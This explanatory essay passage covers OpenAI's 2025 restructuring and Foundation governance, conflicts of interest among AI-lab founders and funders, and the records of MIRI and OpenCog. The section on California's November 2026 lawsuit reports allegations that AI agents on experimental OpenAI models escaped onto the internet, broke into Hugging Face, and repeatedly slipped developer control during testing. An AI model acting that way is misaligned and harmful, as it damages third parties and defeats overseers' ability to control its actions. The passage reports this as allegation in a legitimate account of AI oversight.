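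Under the memorandum, the Foundation's formal right to choose the company's directors comes from the special Class N shares, not from its 26% economic stake. It could therefore sell ordinary shares to pay for grants without losing that right.

The Class N shares also give the Foundation a veto over several decisions. Without the Foundation's written approval, the company cannot change its stated mission, sell the business or a material part of its assets, issue more Class N shares, or weaken the rights attached to them. It also needs approval to issue most new shares that would carry a vote on its directors.

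The most unusual commitment is that OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security, although directors of a public benefit corporation normally must. The Safety and Security Committee can require extra precautions or stop a release even when a model meets the company's risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board. He is not a member of the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see the directors' papers.

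Some of California's terms have little to do with the mission. OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters in the state, and the memorandum mentions jobs and tax revenue. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside the protection of its charitable assets and the priority given to safety.

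### Gaps in the conditions

The Foundation's directors can give up the Class N shares. California would normally get 21 days' notice and could hire experts to examine the plan at the Foundation's expense. But the memorandum doesn't give the state a veto, so to stop the change the attorney general would have to go to court and rely on charity law, much as before.

Both documents give the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors, but neither clearly applies that word to removing them. If shareholders could also remove directors, they might remove one they disliked, although the Foundation would choose the replacement.

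A harder problem is deciding what counts as a safety question. The release of a powerful new model clearly does. A decision to spend billions on more chips, or to cut the time allowed for testing, could count as either business or safety. The company's directors may weigh profits in business decisions but not in safety decisions, so whoever classifies a decision determines whether they may consider profits. The two boards have the same members, except that two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not sit on the company's board.

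Contracts with outsiders can also narrow the Foundation's choices. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft as part of the restructuring. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. A board that wanted to slow the company down would still face the bill for computing, and Microsoft could keep using the methods.

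Critics disagree about how much the commitments achieved. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The dismissal of Altman is an obvious counterexample, but it lasted only five days, so it does little for OpenAI's case. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) also reported concerns among experts and advocates about the details of the deal.

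Not For Private Gain fought OpenAI's restructuring plan, but its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. The group counts 20 concessions, though it still considers the outcome contrary to the charity's mission. It gives most credit to the rule on safety decisions, which seems about right. The nonprofit would have had no power over a release under the December 2024 plan, but one of its committees can now stop one.

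However, the new structure is weaker than the 2019 one in that the 2025 conditions exclude shareholders' interests only from decisions about safety and security. The old agreements put the mission ahead of profit in everything the company did.

### The Foundation's money

The nonprofit's reported assets grew from about $14 million to about $167 billion during 2025. The $14 million was a poor measure of what its position had been worth, because its accounts had barely reflected its claim under the caps or its control of the company. Musk's group had offered $97.4 billion for the same assets in February 2025.

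The OpenAI Foundation gave away $41 million that year, only 0.025% of its year-end assets. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief, reports that the money went to more than 200 organisations, so the average grant was about $200,000 at most. It also reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million dollars of that.

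The comparison with assets is a little unfair for 2025, because the Foundation received its shares only two months before the year ended and couldn't easily sell them. The $1 billion is a better guide to its plans. That is a large sum for almost any charity, but only 0.6% of the Foundation's assets. Several nonprofit leaders told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that they were waiting to see whether the Foundation's giving and openness would match its size. Critics compare the Foundation unfavourably with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has a fully independent board and makes large grants on a predictable schedule.

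The $167 billion depends on the company's share price, which can work against formal control. If the safety committee stopped an important release and the company lost a tenth of its end-of-2025 value, shareholders would lose about $54 billion, including about $14 billion for the Foundation. The committee is legally required to ignore that loss, but it would still reduce what the Foundation could spend on grants.

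The Foundation owned 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, but its stake will fall if the company issues new shares and the Foundation receives none of them. For instance, if the new shares make up 10% of the enlarged company, the stake falls to 23.4%. The Foundation would still have the right to choose the company's directors.

### The planned listing

O'Brien reported in 2026 that OpenAI had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. US rules let a company show regulators a draft prospectus in private, but it must publish the document before it sells shares. The public version would have to state the Foundation's current stake and explain the Class N shares.

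A listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares to fund grants. Selling 1% of its equity at the end-of-2025 value would raise $1.4 billion, more than everything it approved in those eight months of 2026. The Foundation would also face many more shareholders who had invested for profit, and the share price would fall within minutes of any safety decision they disliked.

A coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the memorandum before the listing. According to the Economic Security Project, whose Californian branch is a member, the coalition wanted an independent valuation and a review of whether the Foundation's governance protects its assets from conflicts of interest. The request for a valuation is reasonable, since the Foundation must get a fair price for any shares it sells.

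### California's lawsuit of November 2026

Even after the agreement with California, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company in November 2026, accusing them of making deceptive claims about safety and putting the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

The case concerns a July 2026 attack in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled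 on these allegations.

The safety committee's best-known power, to stop a release, did not cover the models involved in the attack because they were still in testing. Its powers also extend to how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded stricter containment if it had known about the danger in time. But according to the state, the company's own monitoring had missed the warning signs. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the 2025 agreement, cites doubts that a handful of part-time directors can oversee this work. It also says that, just before the attack, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks from its models.

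The complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Claims under these laws don't depend on the 2025 commitments, so the state can win by proving that OpenAI misled the public or endangered it. That is probably easier than proving that the Foundation broke the memorandum, which requires OpenAI to have a safety committee with certain powers but doesn't set a standard for how well the committee must use them.

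The lawsuit also raises doubts about how well the state can supervise OpenAI. Under the memorandum, OpenAI must make senior managers available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and give the office timely information about the company's operations. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas about the incidents with "a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages. If Bonta decides to enforce the memorandum as well, he can do so in the San Francisco court where he filed this case.

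## Conflicts of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to act for one party and also an interest that could sway how they do it. The interest can be money, a family tie, a rival business or a duty to somebody else. If a charity needs an office and one of its directors owns a suitable building, that director has a conflict as soon as the charity considers renting it, even if he is honest.

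Self-dealing means making a deal for the charity with oneself or one's own company. A director who rents his own building to the charity does nothing wrong if he tells the other directors he owns it, leaves the room while they decide, and charges the market rent. Hiding his ownership and charging double would be misconduct. A director with no stake in the building who argues stubbornly for renting it is only disagreeing with his colleagues. Tax law uses the term more broadly for private foundations, which usually can't do business with insiders even at a fair price, though public charities can.

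A list of shareholdings or family ties is usually enough to establish a conflict of interest, but misconduct is much harder to prove because it often depends on what the person would have decided without the interest. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced a lot of evidence about people's financial interests, but the court dismissed his claims because they were filed too late, without deciding whether anyone had abused their position.

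### A donor with a rival business

Musk had a duty to OpenAI because he sat on its board until February 2018. Giving money to a charity doesn't create such a duty. While on the board, he was also running Tesla, which was developing AI for its cars and wanted to hire the same researchers.

Briefs, a business newsletter that covered the trial, reports that Musk told Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI, to stay "close and friendly" while Tesla recruited three or four engineers. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher, left to lead Tesla's Autopilot project. Musk testified that Karpathy was leaving anyway, but Zilis conceded, after seeing her old texts, that Musk had approached him first. Both accounts could be true, but a director would normally try to keep a leading researcher at the charity, and Musk's own company wanted to hire him.

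The larger conflict was over who would control a for-profit OpenAI. By the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company. According to emails and messages that OpenAI published, Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares, to be chief executive, and to appoint four directors, while the other founders would have three seats. In September his wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. for this purpose.

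OpenAI presents Musk's terms as a demand for absolute control, and says he mentioned on one call that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. According to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, Musk testified that his majority stake and his four of seven board seats would have shrunk as new shareholders joined, much as his stake in Tesla fell to about 15%. Bloomberg reported that his fellow founders considered giving him a majority interest, and OpenAI admits that they came close to accepting his terms.

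Musk's email of 13 September 2017 partly supports him. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and described a board that would grow to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would carry 25% of the votes. However, he also proposed that nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Once he had filled his four seats, any two of his appointees could have blocked a newcomer, so his control would have shrunk only if his own appointees allowed it.

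A week later Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that his plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also raised a conflict of interest. They expected Musk to buy the chip company Cerebras through Tesla if the founders decided to acquire it, but Tesla's duty to its shareholders didn't match OpenAI's mission.

Sutskever and Brockman also had a conflict of interest, because they were helping to decide a charity's future while expecting shares in the company that might take over its work. They admitted in the same email that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't challenged Musk's control sooner.

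After the talks failed, Musk proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, where, by OpenAI's account, it would immediately have had a $1 billion budget. Musk would have been on both sides of that deal. Zilis testified that a Tesla board seat for Sam Altman "was on the table" around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). Such an offer could have given Altman a personal reason to favour a merger.

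In January 2018 Musk also refused to support an initial coin offering that OpenAI was considering, because he thought it would badly damage the laboratory's credibility. This looks like plain disagreement, and was probably good advice, since cryptocurrency prices collapsed that year. But in the same email he named a major expansion of Tesla's AI work as one of only two ways to keep up with Google. The other founders had no easy way to tell how much of his advice came from his judgement and how much from his interest in Tesla.

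After Musk left OpenAI's board, he no longer owed the organisation a director's duty. He later founded a competitor, xAI, which gave him an obvious motive to hurt OpenAI but not a conflict of interest in this sense.

### A grant-maker with friends at the laboratory

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017 came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger arrangement in response. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. Karnofsky was to oversee safety and governance jointly with another director and planned to visit about once a week.

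Open Philanthropy disclosed in its announcement that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were also its own technical advisers. Both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy's staff had a duty to choose grants on their merits. They judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted what they were looking for, and said they based this judgement largely on their technical advisers' views. If the advisers they consulted included Amodei and Christiano, Open Philanthropy was relying on OpenAI's employees to assess OpenAI.

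Karnofsky didn't stand to profit directly, because the grant gave Open Philanthropy no equity. Few people in 2017 knew much about both advanced AI and its risks, so a grant-maker that consulted only strangers would have missed most of the available expertise. Open Philanthropy also considered the existing relationships an advantage, because they would help the two organisations communicate. That is a good reason to ask friends for advice, but it doesn't explain why people close to the grantee should also make the decision, and Open Philanthropy described no recusal.

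At its launch, OpenAI stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought laboratories might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. If Karnofsky argued for secrecy in a board meeting, he was offering a different opinion, which was part of the reason for having him on the board.

Open Philanthropy was more careful about the danger of having too much influence. It explained that a funder that provides most of an organisation's money may have to choose between giving guidance that no other backer balances and leaving the organisation accountable to almost nobody. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding. If OpenAI received the full $30 million from Open Philanthropy, that money made up about 23% of its gifts from 2016 to 2020, somewhat less than Musk's 29%.

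Karnofsky's conflict later became more serious. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, worked at OpenAI. In 2021, while he was an OpenAI director, she co-founded a competitor, Anthropic, with her brother and other former colleagues.

### Officers with money in the suppliers

Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI but owns stakes in companies that do business with it. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes a trial exhibit that listed nine such holdings and their value at the end of 2025. The table shows the five for which Reuters gave figures. The size of the Reddit deal comes from GeekWire, a technology news site.

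| Company | Altman's stake | Business with OpenAI |
|---|---:|---|
| Helion Energy (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | 2024 agreement on future electricity |
| Stripe (payments software) | $633 million | Commercial deal |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | Commercial deal |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit (social media) | Sold by the end of 2025; over $600 million at its 2024 listing | $200 million content deal |

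The size of a contract is a poor measure of the conflict of interest it creates. If the $10 billion deal doubled the value of Cerebras, Altman would gain $3.2 million, while a 10% rise in Helion's value would earn him about $170 million. Helion has no revenue, so its value depends on investors' expectations, which interest from a customer as large as OpenAI could affect considerably.

Altman's conflict of interest between OpenAI and Helion is worse in one respect because he owns no OpenAI shares. He owns about a third of Helion, so if OpenAI overpaid Helion by $90 million, his stake would gain roughly $30 million and he would bear none of OpenAI's loss. If he owned 5% of OpenAI, his share of the loss would be $4.5 million. This example is hypothetical, and Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought any power from Helion.

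Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had used his position to increase the value of his own investments. Altman responded that he had stepped back from the important decisions. He had known Helion's founders for years and first invested in 2015, long before OpenAI needed power on this scale. He said the Reddit deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that OpenAI's board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it.

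新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese article that draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, makes the more serious claim that Altman once asked OpenAI to invest $500 million in Helion and gave up after colleagues objected. It also reports that Thrive Capital, an investor in OpenAI, invested in Helion in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion, which raised the value of Altman's stake to at least $4.1 billion. The valuation may have had nothing to do with OpenAI, but it will increase Altman's conflict of interest in any later deal between OpenAI and Helion.

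Ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents closely before its planned listing. A committee of the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman that it wanted to make sure charitable donations weren't raising the value of companies in which insiders held shares. These requests for scrutiny don't establish wrongdoing.

Brockman has both kinds of interest. He testified that his OpenAI stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). That is about 3.5% of the company's $852 billion valuation. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that he has also invested in Cerebras, CoreWeave and Helion.

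Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) quotes a journal entry Brockman wrote in 2017, the year the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked Brockman why he hadn't since given most of his fortune to the nonprofit. Brockman denied being "morally bankrupt" and defended his stake in OpenAI as the reward for his "blood, sweat, and tears".

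There is a practical case for paying staff in shares, which a charity cannot offer. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay. His journal entry is evidence that he wanted to be rich, which makes it harder to accept that he weighed the change of structure purely on the charity's behalf. Wanting to be rich is common among founders, however, and doesn't prove that he betrayed the charity.

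### Directors on both boards

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, the company it controls. This matters mainly when the interests of the two differ. For example, the company needs the Foundation's consent to issue most new voting shares, and the Foundation should ask what it will get in return. If the nine shared directors have already approved the plan for the company, the other two can't outvote them. The nine would also be judging themselves if the Foundation considered removing the company's directors.

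OpenAI could reply that a charity normally puts its own people on the board of a company it controls in order to exercise that control. The two bodies also have the same stated mission. This reply works well for a subsidiary that a charity owns outright, but other shareholders owned 74% of OpenAI Group at the restructuring. If the Foundation gave up a right worth $1 billion for nothing, those shareholders would gain $740 million, and the Foundation would get back only $260 million through its own shares.

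Having directors who also serve the company could slow the Foundation's giving. The Foundation has to sell shares to make very large grants, and heavy selling could lower the share price, which gives those directors a reason not to sell. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the early grants were "an embarrassingly small amount", though the Foundation couldn't easily sell its shares at first.

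Adam D'Angelo is the only one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 still on the board, according to Inside Philanthropy. He also sits on the committee that can delay a model for safety reasons. He knows from experience how difficult it is to act against the company's chief executive, which could make him either more careful or more reluctant.

### One founder on several sides

Ben Goertzel's projects show how one person can hold several posts along the path of a single donation. In the early 2010s, money from Jeffrey Epstein reached OpenCog's work in Hong Kong like this:

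1. Epstein's foundation gave to Humanity+, a US nonprofit. Goertzel's résumé lists him as its vice chair.
2. Humanity+ passed the money to Novamente, a company Goertzel owned.
3. Novamente became the "industry sponsor" of a project at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and paid 10% of the cost.
4. The Hong Kong government paid the other 90%.
5. The university team used the money to develop OpenCog, the software Goertzel had helped create.

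An officer of Humanity+ should consider whether Novamente is the best use of Humanity+'s money, and Novamente should consider whether the research is worth sponsoring. Goertzel had an interest in the answer to both questions being yes. According to LittleSis' *Funded by Ben Goertzel*, he described himself on a later grant as "lead corporate sponsor and very hands-on in helping direct the R&D".

This is a conflict of interest, but there is no evidence of theft. The interim report that OpenCog (2011) prepared for Epstein's foundation openly describes the route the money took and states that most of it was for the salaries of four AI specialists, a game programmer and an artist. Goertzel could fairly add that hardly any independent company wanted to sponsor AGI research at the time. But a government that requires an industry sponsor presumably wants evidence that a business values the research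 enough to pay for it, and in this case the business was passing on a donor's money.

SingularityNET, which pays people to develop OpenCog Hyperon, has a similar problem. If another design overtook Hyperon, Goertzel, as chief executive, would have to abandon an approach he has worked on for decades, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, though he may be right to persist.

Spin-offs with their own tokens, such as NuNet, add a financial conflict of interest. If SingularityNET paid a spin-off $1 million for computing worth $600,000, the extra $400,000 would move from SingularityNET's token holders to the spin-off's, and anyone who held a lot of the spin-off's tokens would gain. The conflict exists even if every price is fair, so holders need to know who approves such payments. The ASI Alliance asked Ocean Protocol much the same question about its community reserve.

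### Epstein's gifts and the Hong Kong grants

Goertzel had a conflict of interest because he had to decide whether his organisations should take Epstein's money, and his own work depended on that money. Epstein had no such conflict because he had no duty to AGI research.

Small gifts from Epstein brought in much larger sums because of Hong Kong's rule on sponsors. Mycroft, in *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million*, a *South China Morning Post* investigation, found that Epstein had given at least US$113,000 to support OpenCog between 2010 and 2015. It linked this to at least HK$8.9 million in government grants, or about US$1.14 million. The government therefore put in about $10 for each dollar from Epstein:

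$1,140,000 / $113,000 ≈ 10.1

Epstein supplied nearly all the private money, whether the HK$8.9 million ($1.14 million) was the government's grants alone or the total cost of the projects. Under the rule, sponsors pay 10% of a project's cost and the government pays 90%. If the sum was the grants alone, the sponsors' share would be about $127,000, and Epstein's gifts would cover 89% of it. If it was the total cost, their share would be $114,000, almost exactly what he gave.

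For the first project, Novamente owed about $40,000 in total, which implies about $360,000 from the government. Epstein's first $20,000 covered half of Novamente's share. When the second half fell due earlier than expected in 2011, Goertzel asked Epstein for another $10,000 and wrote that he couldn't afford it himself, according to Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026).

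Matching requirements also increase a donor's power. In his email *Publicity, funding, book published, AGI, etc* (2013), Goertzel told Epstein that the next year's grants would pay for ten programmers if Goertzel could find the private 10% by the end of December. By his later account, that came to $45,000. He wrote that without Epstein, his only ready way to raise it was to empty his small pension fund. Epstein could therefore have put most of a research team's funding at risk by withholding $45,000, which is less than one programmer's salary in many countries.

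Goertzel says that Epstein never used this power to direct the research, and that he himself paid little attention to Epstein's ideas about AI. Epstein did get publicity. In the 2013 email, Goertzel mentions that Epstein's press releases had led people to congratulate him on a funding windfall, and that he had to tell them there hadn't been one. Epstein also gave $25,000 to an AI laboratory in Ethiopia. Goertzel says this was largely because Epstein wanted to announce that he was funding AI in Africa.

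In February 2013 Goertzel sent Epstein's foundation a proposal, *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence Using the OpenCog AGI Architecture*. Epstein Exposed's *Ben Goertzel*, part of an online index of the released files, puts the request at $3 million. The chance of a gift that size gave Goertzel a stronger reason to stay on good terms with Epstein than the money he received.

According to Goertzel's dated list of the gifts, about $260,000 of the roughly $360,000 total came after Epstein's 2008 sentence. The list may be incomplete, since it shows only $10,000 for 2010 and 2011 together, while OpenCog's 2011 report mentions the $20,000 that came through Humanity+. Goertzel warns that some details could be slightly wrong because he reconstructed the list mostly from the released emails.

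Epstein was convicted in 2008 of prostitution-related offences, one involving a minor. The Beachcomber's *Islander bankrolled by Epstein on and off for nearly two decades* (2026) reports that the day after he left jail in July 2009, he wrote to Goertzel that he was free, and Goertzel replied, "Congratulations!!!!" In 2015, after new publicity about the abuse, Epstein's assistant put a payment on hold "due to the current environment". Goertzel wrote back that the accusers were either making it up for money and fame or describing something among "reasonably mature people who mutually consented at the time". Epstein approved $25,000 that day.

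Goertzel says Epstein deceived him by claiming that political enemies had framed him, and that he believed this without looking into the case. He was going through a divorce, his business was failing, and he was reassured that Marvin Minsky and Noam Chomsky still associated with Epstein. He told the newspaper, "When your research has essentially no funding, it's hard to say no." He says he is disgusted to have been part of Epstein's "reputation-washing" and regrets both taking the money and not checking. Mycroft found no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

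He may well have believed Epstein. But he needed money, which gave him a reason not to look too closely, and the 2015 email does not seem to come from someone judging the donor impartially.

### What the remedies did

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Open Philanthropy disclosed its conflicts before anyone complained, and outsiders know about the shared house and the engagement because of its announcement. But it had already decided to make the grant, so readers could do nothing about it. Disclosure at OpenAI was slower. Brockman's early pay included a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, and he testified that he and Altman told Musk about it in 2017, when Musk asked.

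Disclosing funding from a donor like Epstein can do harm. Goertzel's thanks to him in a 2014 book honestly disclosed where the money came from, but also gave Epstein the public association with science that he wanted.

Recusal means staying out of a decision. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" in OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Molo asked what that covered, he said "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". But before he stepped back, Altman had helped choose the supplier by asking OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouching for it as a good deal. He also took part in the Reddit negotiations, with other people present, but left the final terms to the board.

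Partial recusal is better than none, since it lets other people reject a deal. But a chief executive's staff know which companies he has a stake in, and they may hesitate to turn one down. Altman also said that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time securing energy and computing, so he can't recuse himself from the subject entirely. He left Helion's board in March 2026, when OpenAI and Helion were exploring a larger deal, but as far as the trial evidence shows, he kept his shares.

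A director can go further and resign. When Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, OpenAI said this would remove a potential conflict as Tesla did more work on AI. Karnofsky left in 2021, after the founding of Anthropic. Each departure ended the director's conflict at OpenAI, but Musk's also lost OpenAI most of his financial support, and Karnofsky's meant that Open Philanthropy gave up the seat that had been its main reason for the grant.

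**Independent directors** can make decisions that people with conflicts of interest shouldn't. OpenAI relied on its board to approve Altman's deals, though the events of 2023 had shown how hard it was for directors to overrule him. Formal independence may matter less than character. Sutskever and Brockman wrote in 2017 that Altman had been a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk, and that they had been much worse at it. In Hong Kong, a university professor, Gino Yu, rather than Goertzel, was formally in charge of at least one of the OpenCog grants.

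**Donor vetting** is one remedy, but nobody at OpenCog seems to have vetted Epstein. Goertzel already knew about the jail sentence, but he still needed to compare Epstein's story with the court record, or ask somebody who didn't depend on the money to do it. He relied instead on Epstein's other connections, including his gifts to Harvard and MIT. When a recipient took Epstein's money without checking, it made him look safer to the next one.

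Refusing money was the most expensive remedy. In September 2017, OpenAI's founders turned down Musk's terms, which kept OpenAI out of his control but ended his regular payments. Goertzel never refused Epstein's money. A reserve of $45,000 would have covered the private share of the Hong Kong grants that he was very worried about in 2013, and would have made refusing much easier.

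## What these organisations have built

OpenAI is the only one of these organisations whose leaders say it has built AGI, and they said so seven years after it turned to investors. That is a poor way to compare the organisations, though, because success can mean at least four things:

- **Surviving** means that the organisation still exists and is still active.
- **Delivering the promised system** means building what it told supporters it would build.
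- **Influencing others** means that its ideas, software or people changed what others did.
- **Keeping the original purpose** means still trying to do what the first supporters paid for.

An organisation can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it may survive only because it gave up its original purpose, or its influence may help the people its donors wanted to stop.

### The Singularity Institute's attempt to build an AI

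From 2000 to 2006 the Singularity Institute gave its main purpose on its tax returns as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Most of the work towards it was on paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long design document for an AI beyond human level. In June 2001 he published the first full version of *Creating Friendly AI*, which explains how such a system could keep improving itself without losing its benevolent goals.

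The institute's main software project in those years was Flare, a programming language for writing AI. It launched the project in July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was still telling supporters that the institute needed bright programmers. The institute doesn't seem to have started writing the AI itself, so its early years are little evidence of whether anyone could have built one.

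MIRI's purpose changed in stages. The institute says its founders were in a hurry to build AI because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making AI safe. Its official statement of purpose still fitted, because it hoped to build a safe AI one day. In 2007 it changed the statement to "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". By 2013 the statement began with research and raising awareness and ended with building an AI, only "as necessary".

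For a few years the institute also backed Ben Goertzel's attempt to build AGI. Goertzel became its director of research in September 2007, and OpenCog started with its support in July 2008. He worked at the institute until 2010, well after Yudkowsky had concluded that a carelessly built AGI would be a disaster.

### MIRI's research, by its own account

From 2013 MIRI concentrated on mathematics that it thought a safe AI would need. Its best-known result, "logical induction" (2016), is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

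In 2017 MIRI began a more ambitious programme. Nearly all leading AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters little by little to reduce its errors. This produces capable systems whose inner workings are hard to understand. MIRI wanted a different foundation that would let people follow the system's reasoning.

MIRI gave up on this project as its main effort three years later. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He didn't know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others stayed to try to rescue parts of the project.

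Outsiders can't easily settle which explanation is right. In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping its research private unless it had a reason to publish, partly out of concern that others would misuse it. The work it did publish, which it warned was unrepresentative of the whole, included Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", which describe an agent without assuming where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism", which deals with reasoning when none of the explanations under consideration is true. These are theoretical contributions that a company couldn't use as instructions for training a safe model. Secrecy may have been the responsible choice, but it left donors relying on MIRI's own opinion of how the main project was going.

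That opinion later became gloomier. MIRI (2024) wrote that research on aligning AI had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and it now says on its website that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". Few donor-funded charities are this blunt. Still, the 2020 verdict is better evidence than the later ones, because MIRI had nothing obvious to gain then from calling its own project a failure. It now campaigns for a halt to AI development, and the case for a halt is stronger if safety research has failed.

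### Influence in both directions

MIRI says it was the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligent AI as a technical problem and that it was central to building the field, and there is decent evidence for this. By December 2009, the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discussed Friendly AI and mentioned Yudkowsky. The institute's blog LessWrong and its yearly Singularity Summit also brought in many of the people who later worked on AI safety.

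The same influence may also have sped up AI development. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but if he was even roughly right, people who donated to make AI safe also helped start the companies that MIRI now wants governments to stop.

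MIRI now works largely to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the same year. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), Soares took part in a public debate, and its host, the astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson, ended it by supporting a treaty to ban superintelligence.

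In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with a short film and a website, *Do not accept*. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026), who supports the idea, complained that the advertisement never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, so viewers learn only that extinction is bad. Another reader thought the advertisement was fine because many people already distrust AI companies. No country has agreed to a halt so far, so the campaign has influenced discussion more than action.

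MIRI says it has kept its original purpose, because it has always wanted the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to go well. It also says it should drop any old belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong. However, its first donors paid for an organisation that would build such an AI as soon as possible. MIRI has since reversed that aim completely, perhaps admirably, and now asks the world not to build one.

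MIRI also openly asks donors for discretion over what it tries. In an appeal for its 2025 fundraiser, it said it wanted to try "a bunch of different weird things", each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one in detail. Most of these projects will probably fail, so a donor would need to see many of them to tell whether the strategy was bad or just unlucky.

### OpenCog's long road to an alpha

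OpenCog's aims exceeded its means from the start. Google's Summer of Code programme paid for 11 interns to work on it in its first summer, 2008. OpenCog has not produced the toddler-level robots that Goertzel proposed to Jeffrey Epstein's foundation in 2013. Nobody paid for that project as proposed, but the proposal shows that Goertzel thought the software was much closer to AGI than it was.

The team has since redesigned the system as OpenCog Hyperon. Its central component, the Atomspace, stores facts, rules and programs as one connected network. Programs written in the language MeTTa can read and change this network, including the parts that contain other programs. A logic system, a neural network and a program that improves by trial and selection can therefore all work on the same knowledge. Goertzel expects the combination to do what none of them can do alone.

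The ASI Alliance unveiled "Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1" at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon. This early test version appeared at least 16 years after OpenCog started. According to SecurityBrief Asia, it included improved versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa. In the alliance's announcement, Goertzel described it as a place to try neural networks, logic systems, evolutionary learning and other methods. The framework is a toolkit meant to help build the AGI that people who contributed to OpenCog in 2008 hoped for.

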